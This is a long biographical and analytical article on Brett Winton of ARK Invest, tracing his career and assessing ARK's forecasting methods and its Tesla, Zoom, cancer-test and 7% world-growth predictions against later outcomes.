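# Brett Winton: career at ARK Invest and role as chief futurist

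## Education, early jobs and the move to ARK Invest

Brett Winton is an American investment researcher and the chief futurist of ARK Invest. Cathie Wood founded the fund company in 2014 to invest in disruptive innovation, meaning technologies that make something much cheaper or better and replace older products. Winton joined at the start as director of research and became chief futurist in 2022. Winton now forecasts how new technologies will change companies, markets and economies, and sits on the investment committee of the ARK Venture Fund, which invests in both private and public companies.

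People who follow AI forecasts tend to know Winton for his very large public predictions. While director of research, he forecast that the market for AI software would grow to about ten times the size of the existing software market before 2030, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Brett Winton*. He argues for such views on X, as @wintonARK, and on investment podcasts. In RiskReversal Pod's *Brett Winton* (2025), for instance, he and the host, Dan Nathan, discussed the effects of large-scale investment in AI. ARK sells funds that hold companies working on these same technologies. That doesn't make his forecasts wrong, but readers deciding how much to trust them will want to know where he learned to forecast and who pays for the work.

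### An engineering degree and two early jobs

Winton has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ARK Invest's staff page, *Meet ARK*, and every fuller biography list the degree, but none gives a year. None lists a degree in economics or computer science, the fields that a forecast of AI-driven growth relies on most. Many good forecasters lack degrees in the fields they forecast, so his credentials are little help in judging his forecasts.

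The evidence for Winton's next jobs is thin. According to Zonebourse's *Brett Winton*, a profile on a French-language market-data site, he was a founding teacher at a charter high school in Los Angeles, a publicly funded school that runs independently of the local district. He then worked in business development in the radio-frequency identification (RFID) industry. RFID tags send an identifying number to a nearby radio reader, so a warehouse can track crates without scanning barcodes. The profile doesn't name the school or the company, and the only date it gives is "prior to 2007".

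Neither job appears in ARK's current biography of Winton or in the Milken Institute's. Zonebourse's profile is also inconsistent about his role at his next employer, which is given as private equity investor in the table of past posts but research analyst in the text. The two jobs are unconfirmed but probably real, since a founding teacher who went into RFID is an unlikely detail to make up. Much of the profile's wording matches ARK's, so the sentence about these jobs may well come from an older company biography.

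### Research on Strategic Change

Winton worked at AllianceBernstein, a large American asset manager, from about 2007. The year is inferred from Zonebourse's "prior to 2007", since no biography gives a starting date. According to ARK, he was a vice president and senior analyst in its Research on Strategic Change group.

AllianceBernstein's chief executive, Lew Sanders, had asked Amy Raskin to build the group in 2003. Raskin had trained as an engineer, then moved into banking and later into stock research. *The Best Unmade Plans* (Consol, 2017) describes the group's work as thematic research, which meant looking for investable ideas in economic or technological changes strong enough to alter company performance in several industries at once. Investment firms usually divide research by industry, so one analyst covers carmakers, another oil companies and another utilities. Electric cars affect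 all three industries, but each analyst is likely to see only part of the effect. A thematic analyst starts with the electric car and traces its effects across industries.

The group published long papers on subjects such as climate change, China, molecular medicine, hybrid cars and broadband, and presented its findings every year at a conference for AllianceBernstein's wealthy clients, according to Meridian's *Amy Raskin*. A 2006 AllianceBernstein report on hybrids, from before Winton's time, is a good example of this kind of paper. It was very probably the group's work, although a blog post summarising it, Getting to Enough's *Will Hybrids Solve Our Oil Problems?* (2006), doesn't name the team.

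The analysts argued that the price gap between hybrids and ordinary cars would shrink because much of it came from batteries and electronics, which get cheaper quickly. As the gap shrank, people would buy hybrids for their faster acceleration as well as the fuel savings. Plug-in hybrids would come next, and since 40% of Americans travelled 20 miles or less a day, even a short electric range would let many of them do their routine driving without petrol. The analysts projected that oil use by cars and light trucks would rise to 21.5 million barrels a day in 2010 and fall to 16.1 million by 2030, half of what the International Energy Agency projected for that year. They then discussed the foreign policy of oil-importing countries and the grim prospects of the exporters.

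This argument about hybrids resembles ARK's later research, in which a component gets cheaper, adoption follows, and the analyst projects the effects well beyond the original industry to reach a figure far from the official one. The blogger at Getting to Enough immediately noticed a weakness. If hybrids reduce demand for oil, petrol gets cheaper, hybrids become less appealing, and the mass production that was supposed to make them cheap takes longer to arrive. Anyone who forecasts from a falling cost has to work out what the fall itself will change, which is much harder than extending the cost curve.

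Raskin raised a different difficulty in Chevy Chase Trust's *Q & A with Amy P. Raskin*, an interview about her move to that firm in 2014. She argued that most progress benefits consumers, not corporations. A thematic investor therefore has to be right about the technology and also find companies that can keep some of the gain, when new competitors can enter most markets more easily than before. Winton's technology forecasts should be judged separately from his share-price forecasts, because someone can be right about electric cars and wrong about the shares of a company that makes them.

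ARK lists four of Winton's research topics at AllianceBernstein: global energy under carbon dioxide regulation, social media and the rise of Facebook, the reshaping of financial services, and the emergence of electric vehicles. The list includes no dated predictions, so readers can't use it to judge whether he was right. AI isn't among the topics, so any record he has as an AI forecaster begins at ARK.

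Winton also advised portfolio managers and served on the strategy committee for AllianceBernstein's thematic portfolio, which Wood oversaw. Perhaps because of this work, Chen (2022) mistakenly called him a former AllianceBernstein portfolio manager in the Bloomberg story *Cathie Wood’s Ark has a new plan to deal with its ETF*. ARK gives his title there as senior analyst, and the Milken Institute gives it as lead analyst in the strategic change group.

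A portfolio manager decides what to buy and sell and so builds a record of returns, while an analyst gives advice. AllianceBernstein's *Form 10-K* (2009), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists 325 research analysts and 171 portfolio managers at the end of 2008, and describes the company's investment-side analysts as supporting the managers. ARK's account is more reliable than Chen's single line on this point because it is more detailed, and a firm has every reason to print the grander title if its employee held it. So Winton almost certainly brought no investment record of his own from AllianceBernstein. Critics blamed Wood when her funds there did worse than the market in the 2008 crash. Winton's committee seat, which he held for an unknown length of time, is too little evidence to blame him for those results or credit him with the better years.

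### What ARK sells, and why it gives its research away

Wood spent twelve years at AllianceBernstein as chief investment officer of Global Thematic Strategies and managed over $5 billion. She wanted to offer actively managed exchange-traded funds built around disruptive innovation. AllianceBernstein thought the idea was too risky, so she left and founded ARK, which she registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission in January 2014.

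An exchange-traded fund (ETF) pools investors' money and has shares that trade on a stock exchange throughout the day. Most ETFs copy an index such as the S&P 500, but in an actively managed ETF, managers choose the stocks. ARK launched its first four actively managed ETFs in the autumn of 2014, with seed money from the investor Bill Hwang. One of them, the ARK Innovation ETF (ARKK), became the flagship.

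ARK sorts its research into five technology groups, which it calls innovation platforms: AI, robotics, energy storage, public blockchains and multiomics. Multiomics is the study of genes together with other molecules that show what a cell is doing, such as RNA and proteins. Chen's 2022 list of the platforms had genomic sequencing instead of multiomics.

Like most fund managers, the firm makes its money by charging a small percentage of the assets in its funds each year. A fund that holds $10 billion and charges 0.75% brings in $75 million a year. If the assets halve, so does the fee, whether prices fell or investors left. In 2008, while Winton was at AllianceBernstein, its assets under management fell by 42.3%, to $462 billion, and its net revenues fell by 22.3%.

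A forecast can make money for ARK in more than one way. It may lead the managers to buy holdings that rise in value. It may also persuade outsiders to buy the fund, which increases ARK's fees years before anyone can know whether the forecast was right. This incentive doesn't show bad faith, but it does encourage high forecasts for the technologies ARK invests in, and readers should probably discount them a little for that reason.

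The same incentive helps to explain why ARK posts much of its research online for free. Fund managers usually keep their research private, because a rival who reads it can buy first. ARK's staff page says the firm wants a "more transparent and democratized investment process", and this reason has some merit, since small investors rarely see the models behind a professional's price target. But secrecy would also protect ARK less than it protects a hedge fund, because ARK's ETFs disclose their holdings daily and competitors can see what the firm bought even without the research. Publishing also lets outside engineers and scientists point out errors, and it advertises the firm, which employs a marketing associate whose duties include packaging the research team's insights into videos.

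Whatever the motive, this openness mostly helps anyone trying to assess Winton, because people can later check a public forecast that includes a number and a date. Many investment firms don't publish such forecasts.

### Joining Wood's firm

Winton talked about the early days on a podcast from around the end of 2020. Barrow's *Innovative Technology Investing w/ Brett Winton of Ark Investment* lists a segment of about nine minutes on working with Wood. The written biographies don't cover who approached whom, or why Winton left an established company for one that had nothing yet to sell. They do show that Wood had overseen the committee on which Winton served, so she already knew his work when she hired him.

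Winton joined ARK Invest in early 2014, but sources differ on the month. ARK now gives January, the month in which Wood registered the firm. *Brett Winton*, a biography on BMO Global Asset Management's site, gives February, as does Zonebourse. The BMO biography otherwise matches ARK's almost word for word, which suggests that BMO copied an earlier version and ARK later changed the month. The two pages therefore count as one source wherever they agree.

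There is a longer gap just before that. Zonebourse lists the AllianceBernstein job as ending on 31 December 2012, more than a year before the start date it gives for ARK. Databases often enter 31 December when they have only the year, so the exact day is unreliable, but no biography accounts for 2013. Raskin left AllianceBernstein in the same period and started at Chevy Chase Trust on 3 February 2014. It is unknown whether the two departures were related.

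ARK also writes in its biography of Winton that he has worked alongside Wood for "almost 15 years", which appears outdated. Counting from about 2007, the figure would have been correct around the time of his 2022 promotion, but it should be nearer to 20 by the end of 2026. ARK has evidently left this sentence unchanged while keeping the rest of the page up to date, including adding employees who joined in March 2026. BMO's copy of the biography has the same phrase.

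Winton was one of the first people to join ARK, and was its director of research for some months before its first funds began trading in autumn 2014. Tom Staudt, who built ARK's trading desk and is now its president, joined in June of that year.

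## How Winton directed ARK's research, 2014 to 2022

As director of research, Winton oversaw all of ARK's forecasts and underwriting, according to the Milken Institute. Underwriting here means working out whether an investment's likely return justifies its price. He also managed the analysts and the open publication of ARK's research and models.

Winton didn't build every model himself or make the final decisions on trades. Tasha Keeney, an ARK analyst, wrote the best-known Tesla reports. Wood credited Winton with guidance on the March 2021 version, according to Mackay's *Tesla share price to $3,000 by 2023!* (2021). Wood has ultimate responsibility for investment decisions, according to ARK Invest's staff biographies. Readers can therefore learn a fair amount about Winton's judgment as a supervisor from the forecasts of these years, but less from the funds' trades.

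Winton set out the thinking behind the research in his own paper, *Disruptive Innovation* (Winton, 2019). Its biographical note dates his time at AllianceBernstein to 2007–2012 and confirms the job in the RFID industry. According to the note, he first directed ARK's research from outside, through iamB Consulting, which he founded to assess the effects of innovation for investors and fast-growing companies. The consultancy may account for the missing year of 2013.

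### From a falling cost to a share price

ARK's method starts with a technology whose cost is dropping quickly. To project the drop, the analysts use Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost per unit falls by a constant percentage. ARK Invest's *What is Wright's Law?* gives the formula as

Y = aX^b

where Y is the average cost per unit, X is the cumulative number of units, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a negative number that sets how steeply costs fall. The US Government Accountability Office uses the same formula in GAO's *Unit Formulation*, but there Y is the cost of the latest unit instead of the average.

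ARK Invest (2024) put the fall in battery costs at 28% for each doubling of cumulative production, which makes b about −0.47. Suppose batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour when manufacturers have produced a billion kilowatt-hours in total. The cost would then be $72 at two billion, about $52 at four billion, and about $37 at eight billion.

The formula depends on cumulative production, not time. If factories keep producing a billion kilowatt-hours a year, their cumulative total takes seven years to grow from one billion to eight. If they expand fast enough to double the total every year, it takes three. This is the main difference from Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles on a fixed schedule. Winton argued on ARK's podcast, in *Wright's Law*, that Wright's version is the better forecasting tool. In an independent analysis described by MIT News, Wright's law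 performed best of several formulas tested against decades of technological progress, with Moore's law close behind.

Forecasting the cost of batteries in 2030 requires forecasting how many batteries people will buy by then, which itself depends on the cost. ARK handles this circularity by estimating the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much sales rise when the price falls. If sellers pass on a 28% cost reduction in full, they have to sell about 39% more units to keep revenue level. ARK looks for products where sales should rise by much more than that, usually because a lower price brings in a new kind of customer. This estimate is much less certain than the cost curve, because nobody has yet observed demand at the lower price.

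To value a company, the analysts then estimate how much of the market it will win, what profit it will make on those sales, and what multiple of that profit investors will pay for the business in about five years. Each estimate is uncertain, so in its big company models ARK gives every input a range. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input, calculates a share price, and repeats the process up to a million times. ARK publishes the average result as its expected value, and calls the 25th and 75th percentiles the bear and bull cases.

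The million runs can make the result look better founded than it is. The result depends on ARK's ranges, and more runs won't correct ranges that are too optimistic. ARK also describes the inputs as independent. If the program does draw each one separately, it will understate the chance of several things going wrong together, as they tend to at a struggling company.

### The 2019 paper

In *Disruptive Innovation*, Winton tried to show that an unusual number of important technologies were maturing at once. He began with what economists call general purpose technologies, which get much cheaper, spread through many industries and make further inventions possible. He scored 16 past technologies from 1 to 10, based mostly on how many economic historians classed them that way. Steam and electricity got 10, while computers and the internet got 6.

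Winton then assumed that every such technology affects productivity along the same 35-year curve. For about the first seven years, the technology holds productivity back because businesses have to replace old equipment and reorganise. The gains come over the next 14 years and fade over the last 14. He scaled each curve by the technology's score and added the curves together. When he included 14 current technologies, the combined wave was three times the height of any earlier one, with a peak about nine years away, around 2028.

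ARK's inputs made a record wave close to inevitable. The result depends heavily on the scores for current technologies, which ARK assigned by guessing what future historians would think. Blockchain got 7, more than computers or the internet. The 14 current technologies, which reached the market between 1986 and 2015, total 48 points, while the 16 historical ones total 62, spread over more than two centuries. ARK also counted neural networks, cloud computing, mobile devices and the internet of things separately, but gave computers a single entry.

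Winton acknowledged that economists struggle to measure these effects, that different technologies spread at different speeds, and that some historians doubt the whole theory. He called the forecasts crude, "intentionally so given the time horizon".

The technologies accounted for less than $6 trillion of the world's stock market value in 2019, and Winton expected them to generate more than $50 trillion over the next 10 to 15 years. More than a third would come from AI and about a fifth from cryptocurrencies and similar assets. The forecast isn't due until 2029 at the earliest, but the AI part looks good so far, since Nvidia alone passed $5 trillion in market value in 2025. Winton also predicted in the paper that electric cars would compete on price with traditional cars within three years, but in 2022 the average new electric car in the United States still cost over $10,000 more than the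 average new car, a gap widened by luxury models.

### Tesla: the forecast that worked

In August 2018 Elon Musk was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share. Wood argued in an open letter to him that the price was far too low because the shares, then trading at about $320, could be worth between $700 and $4,000 in five years. The top figure relied on Tesla expanding beyond cars into businesses such as autonomous taxis. Musk thanked her for the letter, and Wood acknowledged that many investors doubted the $4,000 figure, according to CBS News' *Tesla Investor To Musk*.

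In 2019 ARK used GitHub, a code-sharing site, to publish an updated version of the model behind the letter, and invited people to change the assumptions. The shares had fallen to $195 by then, but ARK estimated that they would reach $560 to $1,200 by 2023 even if Tesla never produced a self-driving car.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, soon took up the invitation, objecting that ARK had produced "a pricing, not a valuation". A valuation estimates the cash a company will generate each year, after taxes and investment in growth, and discounts it for time and risk. ARK had instead estimated Tesla's 2023 earnings and multiplied them by what investors might pay per dollar of earnings. The shortcut matters for a carmaker, which has to build factories before it can sell more cars. If Tesla issued new shares to pay for the factories, each existing share would be worth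 less. ARK did allow for $10.6 billion of new shares, but assumed they would sell at $360, nearly double the market price. In *Tesla*, Damodaran used a more realistic share count and cut ARK's bear case from $560 to between $200 and $250. He called the bull case, which assumed a huge fleet of robotaxis by 2023, "more fairy tale than valuation".

Damodaran was right about the method, but ARK was much closer on the price. Tesla split its shares five for one in 2020 and three for one in 2022, so a price of $4,000 in 2018 is equivalent to about $267 today. Daniel (2024) noted in *Cathie Wood’s ARK Invest predicts Tesla stock will surge 1,350%* that the shares reached that level in January 2021. They later fell by half, but ended 2023 at about $248, more than eleven times their price when Wood wrote the letter. The bear case that Damodaran had considered too optimistic required Tesla to sell 1.7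 million cars in 2023 at a 6.1% operating margin. Tesla sold about 1.8 million and made about 9%. The share price also rose so much in 2020 that Tesla could raise over $12 billion by issuing new shares without much dilution.

ARK's call on Tesla was very good, and few professional investors made it, but its reasons were only half right. Tesla had no robotaxis in 2023, so the shares got close to ARK's top figure without the business that was supposed to justify it. ARK deserves credit for seeing how many cars Tesla could sell and how much investors might pay for its prospects, but its timing for self-driving was badly wrong.

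### Tesla: the later targets

ARK kept raising its target and moving the date back. The table adjusts all the prices for the 2022 split.

| Published | Target year | Expected value | Bear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2025 | $1,000 | $500 |
| April 2022 | 2026 | $1,533 | $967 |
| April 2023 | 2027 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| June 2024 | 2029 | $2,600 | $2,000 |

The first of these forecasts has now come due, and it was wrong. Tesla ended 2025 at about $450, below even the bear case. Tully (2021) had pointed out the problem in *TSLA at $3,000?* when the target came out. He calculated that ARK expected Tesla to sell around 9 million cars in 2025, which would give it about 85% of all the growth in the world car market. ARK also forecast revenue of $507 billion. Tully estimated that the forecast implied a net profit margin of 25%, compared with 6% at Volkswagen and 7% at Toyota before the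 pandemic. Tesla delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, and its revenue was about $95 billion.

The 2026 target also looks unlikely to be met, since the shares had to more than double during the year just to reach the bear case. ARK published the later two targets around the time Winton changed roles or after his years as director, but they use the same method and show its results.

Robotaxis made up a growing share of Tesla's expected value in ARK's forecasts. The share was 60% in *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2026* (Keeney, 2022), 67% in *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2027* (ARK Invest, 2023), and nearly 90% a year later. Keeney's team calculated in 2024 that without robotaxis, which Tesla hadn't launched, ARK's target would fall from $2,600 to about $350.

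ARK also became more confident that Tesla would launch a robotaxi service, even as years passed without one. It gave Tesla a 30% chance of full autonomy by 2024, then a 50% chance by 2025. In the 2022 model, Tesla failed to launch robotaxis within five years in only 9% of the simulations, and by 2024 ARK thought the chance of such a failure was negligible. Progress in AI was a fair reason for more confidence, but that confidence also removed the bad outcomes from the bear case. The 2019 bear case was a Tesla without self-driving cars, while ARK's example of a bear outcome in the 2023 model had the company selling 10.3 million cars in 2027 and earning $200 billion from robotaxis.

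In ARK's 2023 simulations, the average robotaxi launch date was late 2024. Tesla was running robotaxis in Austin by September 2025, but with a human operator on board, according to Axios' *Musk* (2025). If a supervised service counts, the delay was about a year, which is fairly short for a forecast about self-driving cars. Even so, it substantially lowers ARK's price target, because the model is highly sensitive to the launch year.

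### Do open models answer the critics?

ARK usually responds to criticism by saying that readers can see its assumptions and change them. Keeney compared this with open-source software, which improves because strangers find the faults. The comparison is reasonable, since Damodaran could identify the problem with the share count only because ARK had published its spreadsheet.

Openness helps less when the problem is something the analysts left out. Jack Ciesielski, an accounting expert whom Tully interviewed, accepted that a company as uncertain as Tesla calls for educated guesses within limits, but he thought the 2021 analysis left out the competition. Volkswagen, Ford and General Motors were spending heavily on electric cars, and a price war would have hurt both Tesla's sales and its margins. A reader could enter lower numbers for both, but those would also be guesses, and the reader would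 have no better way to choose between them and ARK's.

Publishing the model's assumptions doesn't make its headline figure any more likely to be right, and most people hear that figure without ever opening the model. The figure can also move the market. Tesla's shares rose 6.2% on the first trading day after ARK published its $3,000 target, a gain that Tully attributed to the forecast. ARK's funds held over $3.2 billion of Tesla shares at the time.

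### Zoom at $1,500

In June 2022 ARK published a 2026 share-price target of $1,500 for Zoom, with a bear case of $700 and a bull case of $2,000. The article appears under Winton's name on ARK's staff page, so it is the clearest share-price forecast by which to judge him. He shared responsibility for it with two ARK analysts, Will Summerlin and Andrew Kim, who presented the thesis as theirs on ARK's podcast.

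The argument began with ARK's forecast that 75% of the world's knowledge workers would work remotely at least some of the time by 2026, up from 51% in 2021, as ETF Trends reported. ARK dismissed employers' orders to return to the office as trial and error. It expected Zoom's users to grow from 212 million to 291 million, with half of them paying, according to Moneywise.

That is only 37% more users, while the share price had to rise more than tenfold, so nearly all of the gain had to come from making more money from each user. Microsoft was meanwhile bundling its rival product, Teams, with office software that many companies already bought. The forecast has failed by a huge margin. Zoom's shares ended 2025 below $100, lower than when ARK published the target, and would have had to rise at least fifteenfold in 2026 to reach $1,500. Even the bear case required a sevenfold rise.

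Hybrid work outlasted the pandemic in many offices, so the social part of the forecast was reasonable. But Zoom didn't earn the profits, which is the danger Raskin described.

### Cancer blood tests

According to his biography for a 2021 Milken Institute conference, Winton believed that within five years almost every early-stage cancer would be detectable from a vial of blood for less than $300. This forecast doesn't involve a share price, so investors' moods and Wood's trading can't affect whether it comes true.

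The reasoning fits ARK's method. The cost of reading DNA had collapsed, and tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood. But a small early tumour may shed so little that a tube of blood contains almost none, and cheaper sequencing doesn't solve that. Winton seems to have treated this biological limit as mainly a matter of cost. Galleri, the best-known multi-cancer test, went on sale in 2021 at $949. In its main validation study it detected about 17% of stage I cancers. No multi-cancer test on sale by the end of 2025 met both of Winton's conditions, and the detection rate was much further off than the price.

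### What the fund's returns can show

ARKK, the flagship fund, gained about 150% in 2020, then lost about 23% in 2021 and 67% in 2022. Someone who held it through all three years lost more than a third of their money. From its launch in October 2014 to the end of 2022, roughly Winton's time as director, the fund returned about 7% a year, compared with about 10% for the S&P 500 with dividends included. Many investors did worse than the fund because they bought shortly before its peak in February 2021.

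These returns count against the idea that ARK's research gave its investors a reliable advantage. But they measure Winton's forecasting only roughly, because Wood decided which shares to buy, how many, and when to sell. Rising interest rates also hit fast-growing companies especially hard in 2022. In some cases, such as Zoom, the research and the portfolio both failed. *Cathie Wood's ARK Invest predicts bull run for Zoom* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that Zoom was ARKK's largest holding when ARK published its target. But ARKK sold the last of its Nvidia shares in January 2023, just before most of their rise, even though Winton's 2019 paper had ranked neural networks, which ran on Nvidia's chips, among the most valuable technologies of the age.

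## Chief futurist since 2022 and the Big Ideas growth forecast

ARK made Winton its first chief futurist on 7 September 2022, during its flagship fund's worst year so far. According to ARK Invest (2022), he would "create and develop a unique role in the asset management industry". His job was to forecast the impact of disruptive technologies and study convergence, ARK's term for one technology increasing the growth of another. He stayed on the ARK Venture Fund's investment committee.

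The firm promoted four senior analysts to director the same day. According to Business Observer, Tasha Keeney would oversee financial modelling across the research teams, while Sam Korus would guide the work on autonomous technology and robotics, Simon Barnett the life sciences, and Frank Downing the internet. The directors would report to Wood, so Winton apparently stopped managing the analysts himself. In Paychex's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a podcast from around spring 2023, he said he steered the top-down research, such as how many electric cars people will buy, and helped the analysts to model it. His forecasts for whole technologies and the economy are therefore a better measure of his work since 2022 than ARK's price targets for single companies.

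### Is Winton Wood's heir?

Wood said the reorganisation would build deeper expertise in each field and bring out the links between fields. That is a sensible reason to create the post, because one analyst can be right about batteries and another about AI, yet both can miss the effect of combining the two technologies in a self-driving taxi.

Eric Balchunas, an ETF analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, was less impressed. He told Chen that Wood sells the future, and called chief futurist a "new kind of flashy title". He also guessed that Winton was "probably the heir apparent", because ARK had led its announcement with him, though he didn't expect Wood to retire soon.

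Little since then supports the guess about succession. Wood was still chief executive and chief investment officer in January 2026 (ARK Invest, 2026). The 2022 reorganisation also gave Nicholas Grous and Dan White portfolio roles that could in time lead to control over investments. *ARK Alters Management on Passive ETF Lineup* (Caruso Fitzgerald, 2022) reported that William Scherer, a trading manager, took over two of ARK's index funds from Wood that same month. Winton runs no fund. If Wood left, ARK would probably divide her work, with Winton as the obvious public voice for the research and someone else choosing the shares.

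### Big Ideas and the convergence scores

ARK has published its research report, *Big Ideas*, every year since 2017. It covers about a dozen technologies and gives forecasts for each. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2023* (2023) advises every investor, in its introduction, to put some money into innovation. Winton is the named researcher on the opening chapters of the 2023 and 2024 editions, which are about convergence, and on "The Great Acceleration", which opens the tenth edition in 2026.

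These chapters use a method ARK calls convergence scoring. Analysts estimate how far progress in each of 14 technologies could raise the market value of each of the others. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 1 means a tenfold increase and a score of 2 means a hundredfold increase. In 2023 neural networks, the software behind modern AI, had a combined score of 4.3 for their effect on other technologies, more than double that of any other technology. Autonomous mobility, which includes robotaxis, stood to gain the most from the others. Its score of 2.2 implies that they could increase its market value about 160-fold.

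As in Winton's 2019 paper, ARK assigns all the scores itself, and it acknowledges in the small print that they depend on its own views. Small errors grow quickly because adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers. If the analysts overrate four influences on robotaxis by 0.25 each, they will overstate the potential market tenfold.

The same problem affects a statistic in the latest edition. Winton (2026) reported in *ARK Big Ideas 2026* that the strength of the connections between technologies rose 35% in 2025. ARK calculates this strength from its own scores, so the increase shows how far its analysts changed their minds. They may have had good reasons, but the increase isn't independent evidence that technology sped up.

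One of their reasons was the idea of putting AI data centres in orbit. Winton estimated that computing in space would cost about 30% more than on the ground at current launch prices, but about 25% less at the prices ARK expects. Launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing could then raise demand for reusable rockets to about 60 times what ARK had previously modelled. The estimate depends on launch prices that nobody has yet charged. Winton also sits on the committee of the ARK Venture Fund, which has held SpaceX as one of its largest investments.

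Winton's forecast for the cost of AI has done much better. In 2022 he predicted that the cost of training a neural network would halve every nine months, a fall of about 60% a year. By ARK's own figures, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fell faster, from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, or about 70% a year. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that better methods had been halving the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, before counting cheaper chips. The forecast concerns a fixed level of ability, so it is compatible with AI companies spending far more on each new model.

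### Four routes to faster growth

Winton gives four ways in which a new technology can speed up economic growth, and uses robotaxis to illustrate them:

1. Companies invest more, in this case by replacing the car fleet.
2. The investment earns a better return, because each robotaxi covers about eight times as many miles as a private car.
3. Unpaid work becomes paid work. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, leaves out the hours people spend driving themselves but includes a taxi fare.
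4. People get time back, which they can spend on a job or on paid entertainment.

The third route could be very large. In a recorded talk, ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, Winton put the value of Americans' unpaid driving at more than $4 trillion a year in wages. Passengers would pay only part of that, but that part would count as output for the first time. Some of the promised growth is therefore a change in what statisticians count. Someone who pays for a ride instead of driving gains some free time, but the country's gain is less than the full fare.

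The first route is weaker than Winton suggests. He argued that big technology companies had left cash idle and were now spending it on data centres. But banks and governments were already using that cash, and data centres need electricians and turbines that other projects also need. Investment adds most to growth when workers and equipment would otherwise be idle. Robotaxis pose a further problem because a fleet in which each car does the work of eight needs far fewer cars.

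Winton calculated that investment alone could add 1.9 percentage points a year to growth over the coming decade. Data centres can account for only a small part of this. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*, Wood forecast that data-centre spending would rise from about $500 billion a year to $1.4 trillion by 2030. The extra $900 billion is about 0.8% of world output, or less than 0.2 points of growth a year over five years. The rest has to come from robotaxis, software and other investment that has barely begun.

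In the 2023 edition, Winton warned that innovation can also lower measured output. A Tesla Model 3 cost 50% more to buy than a Toyota Camry but about 10% less to own over five years, so its owner would spend less later. The same warning applies to his current forecasts.

### The robot in the house

Winton's most detailed example is a humanoid robot that does housework. He estimated that the upkeep of an average owner-occupied American home takes about $68,000 worth of labour a year. Owners pay others only $2,600 of that, and GDP leaves out the rest because they do it themselves. With a robot, about $62,000 would appear in GDP:

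| Source | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| One year's share of the robot's purchase price | $20,000 |
| Running the robot for work the owner used to pay others to do | $3,600 |
| Paid work done by the owner in half of the time saved | $31,000 |
| Running the robot for chores nobody did before | $7,100 |

In his talk, Winton called this a "more than 30-fold" increase, but $62,000 is about 24 times $2,600. He may have been including the value of extra leisure and a tidier house, which his slide shows separately, but GDP doesn't count those.

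He also claimed that if robots reached 80% of American households in five years, US growth would rise from 2–3% a year to 5–6%. The arithmetic roughly works. Each robot adds about $59,000 after subtracting the paid services it replaces. Winton counts 90 million owner-occupied homes, so robots in 80% of them, or 72 million, would add about $4.3 trillion. That is 14% of a US economy of around $31 trillion, or about 2.6 points of extra growth a year for five years, which would bring growth to roughly 5%. Including rented homes raises it to 6% or a little more.

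The assumptions are much harder to accept. Half of the $62,000 comes from owners taking on more paid work. At an average wage of about $36 an hour, Winton's figures imply that each household does about 1,800 hours of unpaid work a year and would move 900 of them into a job. Across 72 million homes, that equals about 32 million additional full-time workers, in a country where about 160 million people have jobs. Many homeowners are retired, and employers would have to hire all these extra workers at today's average wage while robots were becoming able to do the same work. Without the extra jobs, the boost to growth falls to about 1.3 percentage points a year.

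The $20,000 for the robot is also doubtful. Winton suggested that families would have the money because robotaxis would let them give up their cars. But then much of the new spending would replace old spending, and an imported robot would add little to American output. If the purchase added nothing on balance, and owners took on no extra work, robots would raise growth by only about 0.4 points. The actual effect would probably fall between that and Winton's figure. The boost to growth would end once most homes had a robot, although the economy would stay larger.

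Robots will also arrive too late to contribute much to the growth forecast for 2030. In its robotics chapter, ARK Invest (2026) expected Tesla's Optimus robot to match humans at tasks around 2028, and Winton expected the big investment in humanoids to come in the 2030s. A five-year rollout starting in 2028 would run until 2033.

### Three versions of the 7% forecast

The chart in Winton's chapter shows the world economy growing by 7.3% in 2030, after inflation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast for that year, which he plots beside it, is 3.1%. Wood similarly said that growth would accelerate towards "the 7% plus range by 2030". In his talk, however, Winton said that growth would average more than 7% over the second half of the decade. This is a much bolder claim, because if growth climbed steadily from just over 3% in 2025 to 7.3% in 2030, the average would be under 6%.

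A third version comes from a misunderstanding. After Winton spoke in Florida in May 2026, Business Observer's *Big ideas percolate at St. Pete tech events* reported that ARK expected global GDP to increase by 7.3% by 2030. Readers could easily conclude that Winton expected a slump rather than the boom he was forecasting, because a total increase of 7.3% over five years is about 1.4% a year, less than half the recent rate.

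The 7% figure also predates the Great Acceleration. In his chapter of ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), Winton wrote that growth could average more than 7% over the next seven years, up from 3% over the previous 125. The world economy then grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025. If 2026 also comes in near 3%, growth from 2027 to 2030 will have to average about 10% for the 2024 forecast to hold, and about 8% for Winton's spoken forecast for the second half of the decade. World growth has not come close to either figure in any year of modern records.

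Many economists doubt such forecasts because of bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that tasks that are essential but hard to improve may limit a society's growth. If AI designed a power station in an afternoon, for example, the builders would still need permits, concrete and a grid connection. If those steps took five years, the faster design would save only a few months. AI may eventually speed up the slow steps too, especially with capable robots, but Winton's forecast depends on most of that happening within four years.

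He replies mainly with the historical example of railways, which absorbed a huge share of investment, earned high returns, replaced walking and riding with a paid service, and supported many other new businesses. Wood added that world growth averaged 0.6% a year for 400 years, then rose to 3% after the technologies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. She considers an increase to 7% conservative compared with that fivefold rise.

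History shows that long-run growth can change, so 3% is not fixed, but the change was slow. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates Winton used for his chart, put world growth at only about 2% a year from 1870 to 1913, while much of the world was building railways. Growth was fastest from 1950 to 1973, at nearly 5%. Economists also disagree about how much railways contributed. Robert Fogel calculated in the 1960s that the American economy of 1890 would have been only a few percent smaller without them, though some recent estimates of the loss are much higher.

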